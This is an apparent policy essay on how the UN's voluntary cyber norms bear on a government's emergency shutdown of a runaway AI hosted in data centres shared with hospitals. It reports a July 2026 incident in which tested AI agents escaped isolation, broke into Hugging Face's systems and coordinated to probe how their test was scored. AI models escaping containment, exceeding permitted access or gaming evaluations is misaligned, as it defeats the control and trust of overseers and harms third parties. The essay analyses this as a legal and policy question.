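# UN cyber norms on critical infrastructure and hospitals, and the emergency shutdown of AI systems on shared hosting

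## What the norms say and how an AI emergency tests them

The UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace are eleven voluntary expectations about how governments use digital technology. Experts from 20 states agreed on them in June 2015, and the UN's member states have endorsed them several times since. Under these norms, a state should not use cyber means to damage critical infrastructure, meaning the systems behind public services such as power, water and health care. It also should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, which handle cyber incidents.

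The experts were concerned with hostile operations by states, criminals and terrorists. It has since become plausible that an operator could lose control of an AI system running in data centres whose machines also serve hospitals. A government that disabled those data centres might stop the AI but also cut off the hospitals. None of the UN reports of 2015, 2021 and 2025 addresses such a shutdown, and no state appears to have taken a public position on it. Any account of how the norms apply is therefore an inference from texts that diplomats wrote for other purposes.

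### Voluntary norms and the groups that write them

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. If one of them breaks it, an injured state can demand reparation and, within limits, respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Breaking a voluntary norm does not by itself make these remedies available. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) explains that norms express what the international community expects and give other governments a standard for judging a state's "activities and intentions". A state that ignores a norm may lose trust and attract criticism, but it has not broken the law for that reason alone. The same act can still be unlawful on other grounds. For example, a cyber operation that amounts to a use of force breaches the UN Charter whether or not a norm covers it.

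Short summaries tend to omit this distinction. CCDCOE's *States Should Not Attack Critical Infrastructure, National Emergency Response Teams*, a 2015 notice from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, described norms that "prohibit" such attacks. The norms themselves use "should". The experts kept "must" for their report's separate chapter on international law, where they listed duties that already bind states.

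Two kinds of UN body have worked on the norms. A Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, is a committee drawn from a small number of states across the world's regions. The 2015 group was the fourth on this subject. It included China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Israel and Pakistan, met four times between July 2014 and June 2015, and adopted its report by consensus. Most of its members were diplomats or security officials negotiating for their governments. The report is therefore a compromise that rival powers could accept, which probably explains some of its vaguer phrases.

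An Open-ended Working Group, or OEWG, is a forum that any UN member state may join. It is slower and more repetitive than an expert group, but the whole membership agrees to its reports. This agreement has mattered for the norms because some governments outside the 2015 expert group questioned whether 20 states could speak for everyone.

### The wording of the five relevant norms

Paragraph 13 of the 2015 report lists the eleven norms, lettered (a) to (k). Five of them are relevant to shutting down an AI system. The norms use the UN's term "ICT", for information and communications technology. "ICT activity" is roughly what other writers call a cyber operation.

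Under norm (f), the central one here, a state should not carry out ICT activity, or knowingly support it, if the activity "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or in some other way impairs the use of such infrastructure in serving the public. The experts limited this to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and much of the later argument depends on that qualification. The text does not limit the norm to foreign infrastructure, although the 2021 commentary refers to effects in another state.

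Each government decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, counted sixteen sectors on the American list, thirteen on the Japanese, ten on the Canadian and nine on the German. Some sectors are so broad that the American list includes film studios. Grigsby argued that, with definitions this broad, nearly any disruptive cyber incident will affect some kind of critical infrastructure, and that it is hard to see what the norm clarifies. This objection is weaker for hospitals, which few people would leave off such a list, than for the data centres they depend on.

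Under norm (g), states should "take appropriate measures to protect their critical infrastructure from ICT threats". This covers how a government protects its own hospitals and power grids before anything goes wrong and how it restores service afterwards.

Under norm (c), a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" with ICTs. In law, an internationally wrongful act is a state's breach of its international obligations. A computer program is not a state, so the norm fits a runaway AI awkwardly unless a government is responsible for the program or fails in a duty of its own.

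Under norm (h), a state should respond to "appropriate requests for assistance" from another state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack. It should also respond, with "due regard for sovereignty", when another state asks it to curb malicious activity that comes from its territory and is aimed at that other state's critical infrastructure. Grigsby thought this norm was one of the report's real advances, because requests between national response teams could go unanswered for days, and many contact points in the G8's round-the-clock cybercrime network did not answer the phone. With a fast-moving AI system, a delay of days could decide the outcome.

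Norm (k) protects emergency response teams, also known as CERTs or CSIRTs. States should not conduct or knowingly support "activity to harm the information systems" of another state's authorised teams, and should not use their own teams for "malicious international activity". The reasoning resembles that for medics in wartime, in that everyone is safer if the people who repair damage are neither targets nor attackers.

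### The American drafts

The United States had promoted several of these ideas before the group adopted them. In a speech in Seoul on 18 May 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry set out five principles for conduct "in time of peace", beginning with critical infrastructure and emergency teams. That month Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, presented four proposed norms to a Senate subcommittee in more formal language. Just Security's commentary *“International Cyber Stability” and the UN Group of Governmental Experts* reprinted them and reported that the United States had apparently proposed the first three to the GGE. Those three covered critical infrastructure, response teams and cooperation with requests for help. The fourth, against stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, has no counterpart among the group's eleven norms.

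In its two-page fact sheet *Norms of State Behavior in Cyberspace*, the US State Department that August counted the protection of infrastructure and of response teams among norms "long championed by the United States". Grigsby likewise concluded that Washington had got the wording it preferred.

The United States did not get everything it proposed. Painter's infrastructure norm matches norm (f) almost word for word, but lacks the reference to a state's obligations under international law. Those words were presumably added during the negotiation, and they make the agreed norm narrower than the American one. Painter's provision on response teams was directed at activity "intended to prevent" them from responding to incidents, whereas the agreed text concerns harm to their information systems. If a team keeps its systems in a commercial data centre, shutting down that data centre could harm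 them even if nobody meant to hinder the team.

### Endorsement from 2015 to 2025

A report by 20 experts commits nobody else, so its standing depends on how the wider UN membership responded. Within six months, on 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 on the report without a vote (United Nations, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2015). The resolution welcomed the report and called on member states to be guided by it. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the norms remained voluntary.

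Between 2018 and 2021 an OEWG and a new GGE worked in parallel. The OEWG, open to all UN members, adopted a consensus report in March 2021 that recommended, among other things, that states survey their own efforts to implement the norms. The GGE, this time with experts from 25 states, finished in May. Its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (United Nations, 2021) comments on each of the eleven norms to provide what the experts called an "additional layer of understanding". After the experience of the COVID-19 pandemic, the report explicitly connects the infrastructure norms with health care.

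A second OEWG followed, and its eleven sessions ran until July 2025. Andraz Kastelic of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research traces its discussion of the norms in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026). He found that delegations spoke on the subject more than 800 times. Most wanted to focus on carrying out the existing norms, while a smaller group, prominently including Russia, Cuba and Iran, wanted new norms or a binding treaty. Cuba and Iran also complained that the 2015 process had left most countries out, but Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing the eleven norms. On 11 July 2025, member states adopted the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (United Nations, 2025) and again reaffirmed the norms, along with the expert reports of 2015 and 2021. Discussion has since moved to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

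AI came up in these last talks, mostly as a tool that people use. In the 2025 United Nations report, states noted that language models had made malicious ICT activity easier, for instance through AI-generated malware, and stressed the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. Bangladesh proposed a norm that AI built into a country's systems should be transparent, accountable and unbiased. South Africa proposed a norm against AI-powered cyber operations and "attacks on AI systems". The group agreed on neither proposal. Read literally, South Africa's norm would also have applied to a government that forcibly disables a dangerous AI.

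### The "peacetime" label

Governments and commentators often call these the peacetime norms. The 2015 United Nations report does not use the word "peacetime"; its nearest expression is "peaceful", as in a peaceful ICT environment. The US State Department called them "voluntary norms designed for peacetime", Just Security wrote of norms for states to observe in peacetime, and The Foreign Service Journal (2018), a magazine for American diplomats, called them "these peacetime norms".

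The label distinguishes the norms from the law of war. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of hostilities and gives hospitals special protection, "applies only in situations of armed conflict". The experts wrote this in 2021, and the OEWG repeated it in 2025. Outside an armed conflict, a hospital therefore cannot rely on those protections, and a government cannot invoke the rule that tolerates some incidental civilian harm in an attack on a military target. The ordinary law between states still applies, alongside the norms.

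The norms still apply when fighting starts. Nothing in their wording suspends them, and governments have not treated them as suspended. Kastelic records that a number of delegations, including those of Ukraine, Germany, China, Russia and the United States, cited cyber incidents in armed conflicts as examples of states failing to follow the norms.

An AI system that has escaped its operator's control does not put two states at war, even if it does great damage. A government that wants to stop it will normally be acting in peacetime, towards a country it has no quarrel with.

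### AI emergencies and shared hosting

Here, an AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control and threatens severe harm. This excludes cases where a government or criminal gang deliberately uses an AI to attack a power grid, because those are cyber operations of the sort the norms already address. It also excludes systems that escape control but can do little harm. An emergency shutdown is any step that stops the computing on which the system runs, from suspending one customer's account to closing a data centre.

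The difficulty comes from shared hosting, in which the machines of a data centre or cloud service serve many unrelated customers at once. A hospital that rents computing this way may not know which building the machines are in. Its patient records can share a network, a power supply and sometimes a physical server with other customers' programs. The customers may also be in different countries. The experts of 2021 observed that some states host infrastructure that serves a whole region or the world. In 2025, states named data centres and cloud services among the systems increasingly exposed to malicious activity with widespread consequences.

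In July 2026 AI agents acted outside their operator's control, on other people's machines. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that it had meant to keep isolated. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a way onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into four accounts on four other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had described the models as looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test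 was scored.

The harm was modest and fell well short of an AI emergency. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The company's own staff and software stopped the intrusion on its systems, and no government had to disable anything.

When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried it out "end to end", partly from public services, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the models were its own. Between those dates, an outside government would have known where the damage was, but not necessarily which machines to switch off.

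### A scenario

In a hypothetical case, a runaway AI occupies 400 of the 50,000 servers in a cloud region, a group of data centres that one provider runs together. The region is in the host state. Twelve hospitals in the host state and five in a third state use it. The acting state, which is at peace with both, believes the AI threatens severe harm and wants it stopped.

The AI occupies 400 of the region's 50,000 servers, or 0.8 per cent. If someone can identify those servers and switch them off before it moves, all seventeen hospitals may carry on without noticing. If nobody can tell which servers the AI is using, closing the whole region is the surer method, but it also stops the other 49,600. Cutting the region's outside connections is one of the steps in between. It would leave the servers running but could keep the hospitals from reaching them. How much patients would suffer depends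 on what each hospital runs there, such as an appointment calendar or medication records for intensive care, how long it is unavailable, and whether the hospital keeps a working copy elsewhere.

Which norm applies depends largely on who acts and how. If the acting state breaks into the region from abroad and disables servers, norm (f) is the obvious one to apply. A missile strike on the buildings that house them is not ICT activity, so it would fall under the Charter's ban on the use of force instead. If the acting state asks the host state to intervene, norm (h) applies, and perhaps norm (c) once the host state knows what is happening on its territory. If the host state then orders the provider to close the region, it would be using its authority over machines on its own soil, but the five hospitals across the border would still lose service.

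Norm (k) could apply in two ways. First, the host state's response team may keep its own systems in the region, so a general shutdown would disable the systems of the people best placed to deal with the emergency. Second, the acting state may be tempted to assign the shutdown to its own response team. That team has the skills, but other governments trust it because it does not carry out attacks. The third state has neither the AI nor the servers on its territory. The most useful thing it can do is prepare in advance, under norm (g), by making sure that its five hospitals can keep treating patients when a data centre in another country shuts down.

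## The view that hospitals and critical infrastructure are off limits

On the strictest reading of the norms, no government may use cyber means to shut down machines that patients depend on, whatever else is running on them. The presence of seventeen hospitals in that scenario would therefore rule out such a shutdown. Nobody appears to have applied this argument to AI. It dates from the spring of 2020, when hackers attacked hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, and governments, lawyers and campaigners responded with statements that left little room for exceptions.

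### The attack on Brno University Hospital

On 12 March 2020 the Czech government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. By five o'clock the next morning, ransomware was spreading through the network of Brno University Hospital, the country's second-largest hospital. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Kolouch, Zahradnický and Kučínský (2021), in *Cyber Security*, identify the strain as Defray777. It usually arrives in an email attachment, and it lets its operators explore the network and choose when to start encrypting.

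The hospital responded by disconnecting all its computer networks. Porter, in *Cyberattack on Czech hospital forces tech shutdown during coronavirus outbreak*, quotes its director, Jaroslav Šterba, as saying that individual systems "were falling" one after another, so staff had to turn off every computer. Loudspeaker announcements repeated the instruction, and one at about eight o'clock cancelled all surgery that day. The haematology, microbiology and biochemistry laboratories could still work but could not send results to the hospital's database. Doctors wrote and passed on notes by hand.

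The hospital postponed urgent operations, lost some data permanently and took several weeks to recover fully, according to Botek's *Brno University Hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. Ambulances took emergency patients mainly to St. Anne's, another hospital in the city. St. Anne's then postponed its own scheduled operations to make room for them, Brno Daily reported in *Serious Cyber-attack Targets Brno University Hospital*.

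It remains unclear whether the attack disrupted the hospital's COVID-19 testing and how much it cost. Milanovic and Schmitt (2020), in *Cyber Attacks and Cyber (Mis)information Operations During a Pandemic*, write that the hospital could not do its job as a testing centre, but Porter reported at the time that outsiders did not yet know whether the attack had affected testing. The director of NÚKIB, the national cyber agency, put the damage at hundreds of millions of crowns in its *2020 Report on Cyber Security in the Czech Republic* (2021), but the report's main text gives only "millions". Kolouch and colleagues also give the higher figure, though one of them worked for the agency.

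The hospital had good reasons to cut the connections itself, but this protective step contributed to the interruption of care. The attackers were probably after money, and NÚKIB treated the case as cybercrime. Norm (f) concerns what states do or knowingly support, so the best-known attack behind the push to bring hospitals within the norms probably did not breach them.

### What governments condemned in 2020

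A month later, on 16 April, the Czech agency NÚKIB issued a *Warning* (2020) that told hospitals to prepare for an "extensive campaign of cyberattacks" within days and rated the threat as high. It advised them to make offline backups immediately and to block all remote access that was not strictly necessary. The next day, two Czech hospitals reported attempted attacks.

Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, responded on 17 April. He warned that malicious activity that impaired hospitals' ability to deliver critical services "could have deadly results", as quoted in Vumetric's *Pompeo Concerned by Cyber Attacks on Czech Hospitals* (2020). He named no culprit, but Global News reported his warning that anyone involved should "expect consequences". According to SecurityWeek, he also called on all states not to "turn a blind eye" to criminals operating from their territory, a request close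 to norm (c).

Canada made a similar appeal that month in its *Statement on malicious cyber threats to the health sector*, which called on all actors to refrain from malicious activity that could harm critical infrastructure, "particularly hospitals".

The European Union followed on 30 April with a declaration by Josep Borrell, its foreign policy chief. The full English text appears in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om skadelig cybervirksomhet som utnytter koronaviruspandemien* (2020), published after Norway had added its support. The EU condemned phishing, the spread of malware, the scanning of networks and attempts to overwhelm them with traffic, some of which had affected infrastructure essential to managing the pandemic. The declaration told "all perpetrators" to stop at once because their actions could put lives at risk. It also asked every country to "exercise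 due diligence" against attackers on its soil, in line with international law and the UN expert reports. Van der Meer, a Dutch researcher, observed that the phrase "due diligence" touched on a sensitive question among diplomats.

In a statement dated 20 May by The Star's *Australia concerned over 'malicious' cyber attack on hospitals* (2020), Australia's foreign ministry and cyber security centre condemned attempts to damage or impair hospitals, medical services and crisis response organisations abroad. In DFAT's text of the statement, *Unacceptable malicious cyber activity*, the cyber ambassador Tobias Feakin linked such attacks to the norms that countries had agreed at the UN. Australia was more specific in a submission to the OEWG, quoted by Communications Today. It considered that the existing norm on critical infrastructure "encompasses medical services and facilities", a reading under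 which hospitals needed no new norm.

The Dutch government went further than most. In its OEWG submission, which Milanovic and Schmitt quote, it said it was "appalled" by states that used the crisis to launch or control cyber operations, including operations that disrupted health care. It said many of these were "violations of international law" as well as irresponsible behaviour.

On 3 June 2020 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, condemned malicious cyber activities against health services, hospitals and research institutes. It said these "deplorable activities" endangered citizens' lives when people most needed such services. The Council urged all states to uphold the voluntary norms and offered help to allies under attack. The Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Изявление на Северноатлантическия съвет относно злонамерени дейности в кибер пространството* (2020) gives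 the full text.

Most of this political condemnation was vague about the law. Adina Ponta, a lawyer who had worked for NATO, argued in JURIST's *Hostile Cyberoperations Against Medical Facilities and Their Impunity* that governments should identify the rule each attack had broken. By late May 2020, no state had formally blamed another for any of the recent attacks on hospitals. Ponta also noted that health care has fuller legal protection from cyber operations in war than in peace. This makes the voluntary norms more important to hospitals in an AI emergency.

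### Health care in the UN reports

Before 2021 no UN text named hospitals in connection with norm (f), so a hospital's status depended on each country's own list of critical infrastructure. In its report on 2020, the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB called the Brno attack the most serious incident it handled that year, but recorded no sophisticated, targeted attack that compromised critical infrastructure. This is probably because Czech law placed major hospitals in a separate category, as operators of essential services. A government that relied only on such lists could have concluded that one of the country's largest hospitals fell outside the norm.

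Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States tried to close the gap. Their joint proposal for the OEWG report, DFAT's *Malicious cyber activity against healthcare services and facilities*, would have recorded that all states considered medical services and facilities to be critical infrastructure under norms (f) and (g). It cited separate public statements by China, Canada, New Zealand and others as evidence of wide concern.

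The OEWG left the sentence out of its 2021 report. In paragraph 26, it concluded instead that the pandemic had "accentuated the importance of protecting healthcare infrastructure", including medical services and facilities, by implementing the norms on critical infrastructure. The whole membership agreed to this wording, which still connects hospitals with the norms. But it records only a shared priority, whereas the six countries had wanted a shared classification that no government could later disown.

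The expert group's report of May 2021 is a little more precise. In paragraph 45, which comments on norm (f), the experts wrote that COVID-19 had "heightened awareness of the critical importance" of protecting health care and medical facilities, and they named norms (f), (g) and (h) as ways to protect them. They presented energy, water, transport and telecommunications as "other examples" of critical sectors, so health care is plainly meant to be one too. They added that naming some sectors does not condone malicious activity against the rest. A government that now claimed hospitals were outside norm (f) would contradict both reports.

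Governments have kept returning to the subject, mainly because of ransomware. In March 2023 the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) told the OEWG that ransomware attacks were a matter of "international security and peace" as well as crime. The UN Security Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024. Digital Watch, a news service on internet governance, reported widespread support at the OEWG's last session, in July 2025, for giving ransomware its own paragraphs. These discussions all concerned extortion by criminals, and the states that tolerate or use those criminals.

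### Calls for a complete ban

People outside government could be blunter. On 26 May 2020 about fifty public figures signed *A Call to All Governments* (2020), issued by the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks. The signatories included Mikhail Gorbachev, Madeleine Albright, Desmond Tutu, and the presidents of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Microsoft. They asked governments to declare "in unequivocal terms" that "cyber operations against healthcare facilities are unlawful and unacceptable", both in peace and in war. They argued that the world does not tolerate attacks on hospitals in the physical world and should not tolerate them in cyberspace.

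Two of the signatories, Dapo Akande and Michael Schmitt, are professors of international law. Akande also helped organise the Oxford statement on health care, which a large group of international lawyers signed that month. The lawyers hold that international law already prohibits state cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for essential medical services in other countries. This wording is more useful for an AI shutdown than most of the government statements because it focuses on the effects on medical services.

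ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, wanted a ban that covered more than hospitals. In October 2019, before the pandemic, it had asked governments, especially those with offensive cyber capabilities, to confirm publicly that they would respect norm (f) "at all times". Paul Meyer, its senior adviser, explained in ICT4Peace's *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour* that the foundation chose the last phrase because some states had begun to distinguish between peacetime and wartime conduct, and it wanted them to accept "a permanent and comprehensive prohibition". Meyer supported the new campaigns for hospitals but worried that they would narrow the discussion to hospitals, when he thought power grids, water systems and transport needed the same protection.

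A practical reason to agree with Meyer is that even a hospital with perfectly secure computers needs electricity, water and, increasingly, another organisation's data centre. A rule that protected the hospital but not those services would protect patients poorly.

However, a ban on disrupting any critical infrastructure at any time is very broad, since countries define the category so differently. It would treat a stopped ventilator the same as a delayed film release. It also goes beyond the agreed text. Meyer quoted norm (f) in full, including the qualification about international law, but then called it a prohibition without discussing the qualification. The strict view is more persuasive when it is limited to services on which lives depend.

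### The argument applied to AI shutdowns

Suppose that the acting state disables the whole cloud region to stop the runaway AI while a patient is waiting for surgery in one of the seventeen hospitals. The surgeon cannot open the scan, the laboratory cannot send the blood result, and the operation does not take place. Kolouch and colleagues found that Czech medical facilities could no longer function fully without their computer systems, and that losing them could, in extreme cases, endanger patients' lives. Those risks are the same whatever the reason for the outage, so the government's good intentions do not protect the patient.

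The shutdown could be worse than the Brno attack in one respect. Patients in Brno could go to St. Anne's or other hospitals in the city, whose systems still worked. If twelve hospitals in one country rely on the same hosting region, they would all lose service in the same minute and could not easily take one another's patients.

In other respects a shutdown should be milder. Defray777 encrypts data, and Brno never recovered some of its files. A government that cuts power or network connections usually leaves stored data intact, and it can turn the region back on once the AI is gone. The harm might last six hours, compared with weeks at Brno. But even six hours could be dangerous for patients in intensive care, and a government that is unsure whether it has removed every copy of the AI may hesitate to restore service.

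The strict view also rests on a fear of abuse. If governments accept that an AI emergency justifies cutting off hospitals, the state that wants to do it will usually decide whether there is an emergency. Its evidence may be secret or highly technical. A hostile government could disable a rival's data centres and then claim it had detected a dangerous system there. That claim would be hard to disprove with the machines off and the evidence perhaps erased. Even honest officials would be deciding in a hurry. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, the company under attack did not know at first whose models were responsible.

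In their 2021 commentary on norm (c), the UN experts also wrote that a state providing assistance should "not use the opportunity to conduct malicious activities" against the state that asked for help or against a third state. The danger that a state will use assistance as a pretext is greater when it acts without being asked.

A firm rule against closing a region while hospitals depend on it would also give governments a reason to prepare, by requiring hospitals to keep working copies elsewhere or requiring providers to be able to isolate one customer quickly. A generous emergency exception weakens that incentive, because patients in other countries are then the ones harmed by poor preparation.

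The drawback is that the same rule would protect the AI. A system that copied itself onto machines used by hospitals would become harder to remove lawfully, whether or not it was designed to gain that protection. A careless company could get a similar benefit by renting capacity in the same data centres as hospitals. Supporters of the strict view can answer that AI systems and hospital services should be separated in advance, but that does not help a government that discovers during an emergency that nobody has separated them.

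### Hostile attacks and protective shutdowns

The statements made during the pandemic were about extortionists, spies and saboteurs, and were worded accordingly. None addressed a protective shutdown. Nearly every government called the activity "malicious". *Feds warn of cybercriminals hitting hospitals during pandemic*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Pompeo declaring zero tolerance for activity "designed to undermine" the response to the pandemic. The EU rejected "any attempt to hamper" critical infrastructure. Feakin spoke of using cyber tools to "intentionally damage or impair" it, and NATO spoke of activities "directed against" people whose work was critical to the response.

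A government that closed a cloud region to contain an AI would say, with some justification, that none of this described its conduct, because it had no wish to hamper a hospital and directed nothing against one. A sentence condemning extortion during a pandemic can't be treated as a considered judgment on emergency AI shutdowns. The CyberPeace Institute's call is wider, since it covers "cyberattacks of any kind", but a cyberattack on medical services most naturally means one aimed at them.

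The statements were also less absolute than they sound. The six-country proposal reproduced norm (f) together with its reference to international law. Several of those who wanted hospitals left alone were also ready to use considerable force against anyone who attacked them. In the same statement that condemned the attacks, NATO's members said they were "determined to employ the full range of capabilities, including cyber", against the full spectrum of cyber threats, and mentioned non-state actors as well as states. The Council placed this within NATO's defensive mandate and affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. It did not say what members should do if their response would interrupt a hospital's service. In a July 2025 statement about Russian cyber activity, NATO used almost the same wording and added that its responses would be "in accordance with international law".

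The American Hospital Association welcomed the 2020 statement. John Riggi, its cybersecurity adviser and a former FBI official, called an attack on a hospital a "threat to life crime" and wanted "swift and certain consequences" for those behind it. Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had gone much further in March. In *Message to Cybercriminals*, whose full title declares hospitals "off-limits", he argued that the United States should treat criminal attacks on its critical infrastructure as armed attacks and be ready to respond with proportionate military force if COVID-19 patients died. As a precedent, he cited Israel's bombing of a building that Hamas hackers had allegedly used.

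Riggi and Knake were addressing criminals, and neither proposed that a government give up its own options. If a runaway AI were attacking hospitals, their reasoning would favour disabling the machines it ran on. Calling hospitals "off limits" can therefore forbid a shutdown or support one, depending on whether the speaker means that nobody may harm hospitals or that governments must do whatever it takes to stop those who do.

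### Harm to patients as the test

The best reply in defense of the strict view is based on why the 2020 statements were made. Each speaker gave the same reason, that people might die. Pompeo's warning about deadly results referred to hospitals being unable to deliver care. If this is the reason for the rule, it applies equally to a well-meant shutdown, and the word "malicious" merely describes the cases governments were facing at the time.

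The UN text offers some support for this view. In paragraph 46 of the 2021 report, the experts encouraged states to adopt policies and laws covering any cyber activity they conduct or support that "may impact" another country's critical infrastructure or essential public services. Such activity should be consistent with norm (f) and international law, and subject to "comprehensive review and oversight". The passage applies even if the activity is not malicious. A government planning a shutdown abroad would therefore have to review the plan, including its likely effect on hospitals, but this requirement is much weaker than a ban.

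The law on sovereignty provides firmer support. Milanovic and Schmitt argue that a state breaches another's sovereignty when, without consent, its remote cyber operation causes certain effects there, including physical damage and harm to anyone's health. They take damage to mean a fairly lasting loss of function, so machines that restart the next morning may not count as damaged. An operation that delays urgent treatment and makes patients sicker would still be a breach. On this analysis, harm to patients would be the main legal objection to briefly shutting down a foreign data centre, and good intentions would not remove it.

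The Czech government takes a similar position in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the Czech Republic (2024)*, which lists operations that violate sovereignty if another state is responsible for them. These include operations that cause death or injury, or that disrupt infrastructure with a "significant impact" on public health. The test is based on effects, although the government says it will assess each case individually. Four years after the Brno hospital attack, this is probably the closest any of these governments has come to a rule a hospital could rely on without proving anyone's motive.

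Not every state accepts that violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, and that a state breaks the law only if it breaks a more specific rule, such as the ban on intervention. The United States has avoided committing itself. Milanovic and Schmitt think the British view is mistaken and note that a growing number of states have rejected it. Even on their view, a breach of sovereignty doesn't settle whether an emergency action is unlawful, because international law sometimes excuses a breach. The strict view would refuse such an excuse, or allow it only in the most extreme case.

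That refusal is hard to defend if its purpose is to protect patients. Suppose the AI in the scenario is about to disable a hundred hospitals for a week, and closing the region for six hours would prevent it. Leaving the region open because of the seventeen hospitals would then expose far more patients to a far longer outage. A defender could reply that governments are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and that predictions about an AI are much less certain than the effects of cutting off a hospital. Both are good reasons to demand strong evidence before closing the region, but they no longer justify refusing once the threat is certain and large enough.

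This is why the strict view is more plausible as a near-absolute rule than as an absolute one. A near-absolute rule would allow switching off the 400 servers that the AI occupies, provided that no hospital relies on them. If engineers cannot find those servers, they would have to move the hospitals' most urgent systems elsewhere before anyone closes the region, and warn all seventeen hospitals, including the five across the border. Closing the region while patients still depend on it would be allowed only if waiting would clearly lead to more deaths, and the acting state would have to show this to governments that have good reason to doubt it.

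## The view that the norms leave lawful emergency action open

A government that closed the cloud region could also argue that the norms did not prohibit the shutdown. On this reading, norm (f) applies only to conduct that already breaks international law, so a lawful shutdown does not violate it even if hospitals lose service. The argument relies on seven words in the norm and on a sentence that UN reports have repeated since 2015. The text supports this reading better than it supports a complete ban on disrupting hospitals. However, the argument succeeds only if the shutdown is lawful, and the legal requirements for that are demanding.

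### Two passages in the UN reports

Norm (f) covers only ICT activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". What counts as intentional damage or impairment is a separate dispute. If two countries agree that one will test the other's defences by briefly disabling a power station's controls, the test impairs critical infrastructure but breaches no obligation between them. It would be odd to call that a violation of the norm. Some governments presumably wanted the phrase added to the American draft to keep their lawful options.

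The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) states more generally, in paragraph 10, that norms "do not seek to limit or prohibit" conduct that is "otherwise consistent with international law". This sentence precedes the list of norms and applies to all eleven. It therefore qualifies norm (k) on response teams, even though that norm's own wording does not mention a state's legal obligations.

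All UN member states accepted the sentence in the OEWG's March 2021 report. Paragraph 25, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, adds that norms do not "replace or alter" states' obligations or rights under international law, and that they provide "additional specific guidance" on responsible behaviour. The mention of rights supports the permissive reading, because a government taking lawful emergency action may be exercising a right. Two months later, the expert group repeated the sentence in paragraph 15 of the 2021 United Nations report and wrote that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". Paragraph 33 of the 2025 United Nations report keeps the OEWG's 2021 wording almost unchanged.

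The sentence also fits how the negotiations developed. The expert group that reported in 2013 discussed law and norms under one agenda item. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, describe how later groups put law and the voluntary norms under separate items. Kastelic found that delegations still mixed the two between 2021 and 2025, partly because the word "rules" remained in the title of the norms item. He suggests that the Global Mechanism discuss binding rules only under international law.

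A government that relies on this sentence relies on law whose application to cyber operations is partly unsettled. The expert group of 2016–2017 ended without a report, in part because its members could not agree on how international law applies. Gronke and Steinbrecher record that in the later talks Israel, Australia, Japan and others considered existing law sufficient, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and China were among those wanting new binding rules to fill gaps.

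### Operations that breach no obligation

Some steps against a runaway AI need no legal excuse. For example, the acting state can disconnect its own networks from the region or stop its own companies from trading with the provider. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. They may slow the AI or protect people at home, but they leave the 400 servers running.

Interfering with servers abroad is harder to justify, but one of the few legal analyses of cyber operations against AI is quite permissive. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who teach law at American universities, summarise their 2024 book chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They ask whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI programme by corrupting its training data. They think this would probably not be a use of force, but it might breach the rule against intervening in another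 state's affairs if the United States meant to dictate China's decisions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They conclude that carefully designed operations could avoid breaking any rule, though they say they do not advocate them.

A shutdown should be easier to defend against a charge of intervention, because the acting state aims to stop a program, not to change the host state's policy. The charge becomes more plausible if the host state has already refused to act, since the acting state is then overriding a decision that belonged to the host.

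An emergency differs in other ways from the case Corn and Jensen considered. They wrote about precise tools aimed at one country's research data, whereas closing the region would stop 49,600 servers that have nothing to do with the AI. They were also writing about a rival's ordinary research. In their view, such research is extremely unlikely to be an armed attack and in most cases is not a prohibited intervention, so it gives the United States no right to respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Their summary discusses neither norm (f) nor the plea of necessity. In an AI emergency, the acting state would have a much better reason to act but would do much more damage. If the shutdown made patients in another country sicker, many lawyers would see a breach of sovereignty, and the acting state would need a legal excuse.

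### Consent

The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) treats them as a generally reliable statement of customary law, the unwritten law that states create through consistent practice. They list six circumstances in which conduct that would normally breach an obligation is not wrongful. Consent, countermeasures and necessity are the most relevant to a shutdown. Self-defence, another of the six, requires an armed attack, and governments disagree about whether even human attackers can commit one without a state behind them.

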